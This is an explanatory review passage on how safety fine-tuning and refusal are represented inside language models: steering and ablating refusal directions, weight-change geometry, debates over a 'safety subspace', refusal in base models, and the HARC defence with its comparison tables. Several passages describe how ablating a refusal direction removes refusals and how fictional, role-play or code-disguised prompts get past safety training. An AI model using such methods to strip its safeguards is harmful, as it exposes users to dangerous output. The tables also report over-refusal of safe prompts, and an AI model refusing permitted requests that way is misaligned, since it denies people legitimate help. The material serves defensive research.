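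A signal can track refusal closely without controlling it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for signs of refusal in verbalised internal states while a model handled unsafe medical requests. They appeared in 5 of 14 refused cases while the model read the request, and in all 14 once it was writing its reply. The later signal may only reflect a refusal already under way. In Sarvam-30B, a direction at the output cleanly separated refused from answered requests, but adding it caused refusal in at most one of five trials.

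Evidence for a decision point should come from interventions at different times and layers. Changing the activations before that point should change the outcome, but changing them afterwards should not. Restoring the original activations at that point should cancel the effect of earlier changes.

Adding Sarvam-30B's harm direction at layer 8 during every generation step made the model refuse 93% of the malicious requests it had previously answered. Adding it at layer 12 made the model refuse only 47%, and at layer 14 only 29%. The decline suggests that refusal is decided around layers 11 and 12, but it could also mean that later layers stop using that direction while refusal is still undecided. Restoring the original activations at layer 12 after steering at layer 8 would help distinguish these explanations, provided the experimenters also kept the generated text fixed so that a changed chain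 of thought couldn't carry the effect forward.

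## What does safety fine-tuning change in a model's internal states?

Safety fine-tuning moves a model's activations on harmful requests away from its activations on harmless ones. Models already decline some harmful requests after pre-training alone, so fine-tuning doesn't create refusal from scratch. Researchers disagree about whether the changes form a "safety subspace" that developers could protect or edit separately from everything else the model has learned. They disagree partly because some look for this subspace in the weights and others in the activations.

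### An artificial language with unsafe instructions

In 2024, Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language so they could define exactly what counted as unsafe. Each instruction combines operators (tasks) with operands (what the tasks apply to), and its safety depends on the combination, as it does in ordinary instructions. For example, "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are safe.

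In the artificial version, a grammar generates the operands, which are strings of symbols, and each operator swaps every symbol for another according to a fixed one-to-one table. Some combinations of operator and string count as unsafe. The model first learned the grammar and the tables, then learned to follow instructions, and finally learned to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" symbol, which stands in for a refusal. Jain and colleagues ran this last stage with supervised training, DPO and unlearning, and compared the results.

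They measured whether an MLP activation $a$ was closer to the average for safe inputs, $\mu_S$, or for unsafe inputs, $\mu_U$:

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert$$

A positive $\tau$ means the activation is closer to the safe average than to the unsafe one. Safety fine-tuning produced separate safe and unsafe clusters, especially in deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning pushed them further apart than supervised training did. The unsafe cluster also stretched along one direction. The largest singular value of its covariance matrix grew to 62% of the sum of its singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

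This design should produce one dominant direction, because every unsafe input has the same one-symbol answer. In OLMo 2 1B, more varied refusal openings spread the refusal signal over more directions, so the stretching may reflect the uniform answers more than it reflects harm.

### New outputs for unsafe inputs

To find out what separates the clusters, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights after it, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$, for the first matrix of an MLP. They found that $\Delta W$ writes mostly into the left null space of the old matrix, which contains the output directions at right angles to everything that matrix can produce. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works:

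$$W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second output of $W_{\text{before}}$ is always 0, so its left null space is the second output axis. Suppose a safe input is $(2, 0)$ and an unsafe input is $(1, 1)$. $W_{\text{before}}$ maps both to $(2, 0)$. After adding $\Delta W$, the safe input still maps to $(2, 0)$, but the unsafe input maps to $(2, 1)$. The change in output lies in the left null space of $W_{\text{before}}$ and depends only on the second input coordinate, which is 0 for the safe input.

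The trained models came close to this pattern in their last two blocks. $\Delta W$ had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger effect on unsafe ones. Adversarial inputs that got past the training had activations similar to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected them.

The null-space result is less striking given the model's architecture. Jain and colleagues used minGPT, a small open implementation in which the first MLP matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs. The original matrix therefore cannot produce outputs in at least three-quarters of the output dimensions. These dimensions make up the null space, and even a random direction would have about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 87\%$ of its length there. A comparison with a model that received further ordinary instruction training is more informative, because its weight changes lay less in the null space than those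 from safety fine-tuning.

To test whether $\Delta W$ causes the change in behaviour, Jain and colleagues also replaced the weights with $W_{\text{before}} + \alpha \Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 separated the clusters, and raising it beyond 1 made the model with supervised training more robust to adversarial inputs without hurting its performance on safe ones. This is better evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that increasing the weight change increases its effect on behaviour.

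Finally, they checked their findings on real models with 500 natural-language instructions, some safe and some unsafe. They used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models before safety fine-tuning, and the chat versions as the models after it. The chat versions showed similar clusters. But a chat model differs from its base model in instruction fine-tuning as well as safety fine-tuning, so the Llama results can't show which of the two produced the clusters.

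### Measuring the shift in activations

Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the change in activations directly. They recorded each prompt's activation before training, $x$, and after it, $x'$, at the position of the first generated token. At each layer, they then fitted an affine map from one to the other:

$$\min_{W,\, b} \sum \lVert x' - (Wx + b) \rVert^2$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. They therefore subtracted the identity and used SVD to split the rest into components:

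$$W - I = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The safety residual space is the span of the activation shifts that safety fine-tuning produces. Pan and colleagues describe it with the vectors $v_i$, ordered by their singular values $\sigma_i$.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents harm and the second represents refusal, and that the fit gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0$$

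Training then moves the activation $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 7)$. The only component has $\sigma = 3$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. The activation moves along $u$, the refusal axis, by an amount that depends on its value along $v$, the harm axis. The vectors that Pan and colleagues examine are therefore best read as the features of the old activation that determine the shift, not necessarily the directions in which it moved. A shift shared by every prompt goes into $b$ and doesn't appear in any component.

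Pan and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and trained it further on 1,300 harmful prompts, many with adversarial wording, and 1,300 harmless ones. The average harmfulness of its replies to adversarial prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their results therefore describe what a model learns when it extends existing refusals to disguised requests. The original safety training may have changed the model differently.

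The effective rank of the shift from supervised training peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 in the final layer, whereas after DPO it kept rising. The training targets may explain the difference. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and one direction at the output is enough to separate two labels. The DPO model learned to write full replies, which vary much more.

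A low-rank change can also be large or poorly measured. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so an affine map has 4,097 unknowns for each output coordinate. If the 2,600 training prompts supplied all the activations, many different maps would fit them perfectly, and the rank would depend partly on which map the fitting procedure produced.

### One large component and several small ones

Pan and colleagues call the component with the largest singular value the dominant direction. It predicts refusals well in later layers. Removing it from layer 25 during generation eliminated the refusals the model had learned in the extra training.

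To interpret the smaller components, they traced each one back to words in the prompt. They projected an activation onto a component, took the squared length of the projection, and divided it among the inputs of each earlier layer until every token had a share. In layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to words for a harmful subject, such as "divisive" and "ideologies". The second component responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts.

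The same method can measure how much one component contributes to another in a later layer. For the dominant direction of layer 25, the component for fictional framing had a score of −0.11, so it worked slightly against refusal, while the dominant direction of layer 14 had a score of 0.52. These figures and most of the word lists come from one handwritten prompt that combines a harmful subject, a fictional setting and role-play, so the labels are tentative.

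The sixth component seemed to respond to a pattern typical of one family of adversarial prompts. When Pan and colleagues removed the component, the model stopped refusing prompts from that family but still refused those from the others, which supports this interpretation. Part of what the model learned was therefore specific to the form of its training prompts, which may explain why safety training can fail on unfamiliar wording.

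Training can leave behind changes that do nothing, so each component of the safety residual space needs its own test. Pan and colleagues also argue mathematically that every direction in this space must help with the training objective. They reason that removing a useless direction would leave the objective unchanged, which they say contradicts the assumption that training had converged. There is no contradiction, because the models with and without that direction could be equally good.

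### The case against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a distinct set of directions in the weights that safety training changes, and did not find one. If such a set existed, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning.

In one study, researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its released chat version and took the strongest singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or on harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should have retained much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the maths training.

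The subspace amplified the effects on both maths and harm. The table uses Ponkshe and colleagues' scores to calculate how much of each effect remained when they kept half of the directions. Maths is measured by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the model's replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Maths, candidate subspace | Maths, random subspace | Harm, candidate subspace | Harm, random subspace |
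|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of training more effective and have no special connection to safety. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because in four of the five models the advantage over a random subspace was larger for harm than for maths. The maths scores are rounded and some of the differences are tiny, but the subspace may be somewhat more relevant to safety than they conclude.

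In the next experiment, the models were trained on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Removing the candidate subspace from the resulting weight change made the models less harmful, but also worse at maths. In a separate test, two Qwen models kept their general knowledge and still rarely refused harmless prompts after the removal, so it had not simply damaged the models overall.

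To look for a safety subspace anywhere else in the weights, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different weight changes overlap. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors that span two subspaces, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions. The overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. The change from harmful training overlapped most with the change from maths training, and less with the change from base model to chat model. But the harmful and maths training both started from the same chat model and used the same short procedure, which could make their weight changes similar whatever the content.

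The chat models' training also covered much more than safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests on base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe replies. This is a fairer test in principle, but the training had a weak effect. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, it lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat version scored 1.74. If the training taught the model little about safety, its weight change is weak evidence of where safety lies. They also tested a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with DPO and reached the same conclusion.

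### Does this contradict the activation results?

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 maths problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. They recorded activations at the last generated token, found the main directions for each set and measured how much they overlapped. In some models, the maths problems overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. They conclude that harmful prompts don't have a subspace of their own, and more broadly that safety is "not linearly separable".

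The broader conclusion doesn't follow from this measure. Suppose all the activations on harmless prompts are at $(10, 0)$ and all those on harmful prompts are at $(10, 1)$. Each group spans a line through the origin, and the overlap between the lines is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, even though the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The overlap depends mostly on what the groups have in common, so it can be high even when difference-in-means or a linear probe can tell them apart.

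The result therefore hardly conflicts with the evidence for refusal directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues say. They accept that a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers could edit without affecting anything else.

The activation results give that claim some support. Ablating a refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, so the direction isn't purely about refusal. Further training can also move such directions. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples rotated the harmfulness direction by 54° on average, although Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal largely survived training to comply. The two findings are compatible, since vectors 54° apart still have a cosine of about 0.58.

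Given the evidence against a separate safety subspace in the weights, methods that restrict fine-tuning to protect safety may need to show that protecting their chosen subspace preserves safety better than protecting a random one of the same size, and that it harms other skills less.

### What base models can already do

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows what later training added. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. These models refused 48% of the requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

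These figures come from matching stock refusal phrases, which misses some refusals. They also depend on the prompt. A base model continues text, and the researchers put each request in a template that presented the reply as an assistant's, so the refusals may reflect training text about how assistants behave. A commenter on the post found that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare template and all of them when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant.

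Some base models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, may also have learned to refuse from ChatGPT output in their training data, since they were released after ChatGPT. LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, however, and steering it along its own refusal direction often produced claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

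Kissane and colleagues then applied each chat model's refusal direction to its base model. Adding the direction increased refusals in all three base models. Ablating it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma but didn't work in LLaMA 1. Earlier, Arditi and colleagues had found that harmful requests already move base models' activations along the chat models' refusal direction. So in Qwen and Gemma, later training seems to strengthen a mechanism the base models already had.

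Results in the opposite direction are weaker. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extracted refusal directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the released Instruct model. They ablated the directions on 100 harmful requests and added them on 100 harmless ones. The table shows how often each version refused.

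| Version tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised | Supervised | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
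| Instruct | Supervised | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity with the other two versions' refusal directions was very low. By contrast, the directions that separate true statements from false ones were similar in all three versions and worked when transferred between them. Du and colleagues conclude that later training changes the refusal direction but mostly preserves the truth direction.

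That conclusion is plausible, but in the table the base direction did transfer in one case, making the supervised version refuse 85% of harmless requests. The direction also barely reduced refusals in the base model itself. As with Tajik and Bashkir, it is hard to estimate a refusal direction well from a model that seldom refuses, and a badly estimated vector would fail to transfer even if the mechanism had stayed the same.

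These results, along with the low cosine similarity that Reblitz-Richardson found between OLMo-3's directions before and after later training, suggest that pre-training gives a model some representation of harm and the ability to write refusals, while later training makes harmful requests trigger refusal far more reliably. In doing so, later training may build a new direction or enlarge an old one, depending on the model. Transfer from a chat model to its base model doesn't show which happened, because a vector that makes refusal words more likely could work in any model that can write them.

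Safety training can also begin during pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pre-training text. Before any fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe completions fell from 9.9% to 2.9% on a test that asks base models to complete harmful text, and to 1.0% with another version of the method.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If ordinary safety training leaves harm and refusal partly separate, developers could train a model to link the two. HARC, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, attempts this. In their analysis, some adversarial prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, and others did the reverse. A third kind, which disguises a request as a programming task, lowered both. With the first two kinds, both signals returned once Llama 3.1 8B was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

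HARC therefore trains the model at two stages, while it reads the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of its reply. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

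$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target value. With $m = 0.5$, a prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a penalty of $0 + 0.4 = 0.4$, which training can reduce by strengthening the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, so both signals should stay at or below zero. The same penalties apply to the directions from the reply.

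Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's. HARC applies the penalties in up to four layers where harm and refusal are most clearly separate, and it recomputes the directions regularly because training changes them. It trains only a small set of added weights.

Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling, but the penalty is a sum of two separate terms, so a model could satisfy it equally well by learning to raise each signal independently. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them, as expected if harmful prompts now raise both signals and harmless prompts raise neither. To test whether refusal depends on the harm signal, researchers could add the harmfulness direction in an early layer and check whether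 the refusal signal rises more than it did before training.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with five other defences. Supervised training used the same prompts as HARC, and DPO used a different set of preference pairs. Circuit breakers and RepBend train the model to change its activations on harmful requests, while CAST steers the model towards refusal only when a condition holds. In the table, "attacks" is the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer, averaged over four kinds of attack, and "over-refusal" is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused. "Skills" is the average score on five tests, which cover knowledge, maths, coding, following instructions and conversation.

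| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Over-refusal | Skills | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | Over-refusal | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Supervised | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 64.5% | 32.4% | 16.5% | 70.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6% | 50.9% | 5.7% | 70.1% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1% | 1.9% | 100% | 46.2% |
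| CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 12.6% | 69.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 66.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% | 71.1% |

Of the methods tested, HARC best balances blocking attacks with still answering requests. RepBend blocked more attacks, but only by refusing nearly everything. Adding DPO helped Llama and hurt Qwen. HARC also worked on Llama 3.1 70B, where three of the four kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time.

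The results show that HARC's full training recipe works, but they are weaker evidence for the geometry behind it. Unlike supervised training, HARC includes both the penalties on the two directions and a term that preserves replies to harmless prompts, and that term could account for much of the low over-refusal rate. Chua and colleagues attribute the preserved skills to confining the intervention to a two-dimensional subspace, but only the penalties are confined this way. The weight updates can change activations along any direction. Further training on harmful examples can also undo HARC's protection.

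Requests disguised as programming tasks remained the main weakness. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, and their activations stayed close to those of harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues say that the penalty gives almost no training signal for such prompts because their activations are nearly orthogonal to both directions. The mathematics points the other way. For an activation $h$ with cosine $p$ to a fixed direction, the gradient of the cosine has length

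$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when $p = 0$. A more likely reason is that the training data contained few such prompts, so the model learned to raise both signals in response to features of plainly worded requests. If so, adding harmful requests in the form of code to the training set should help, even if their activations start at right angles to both directions.
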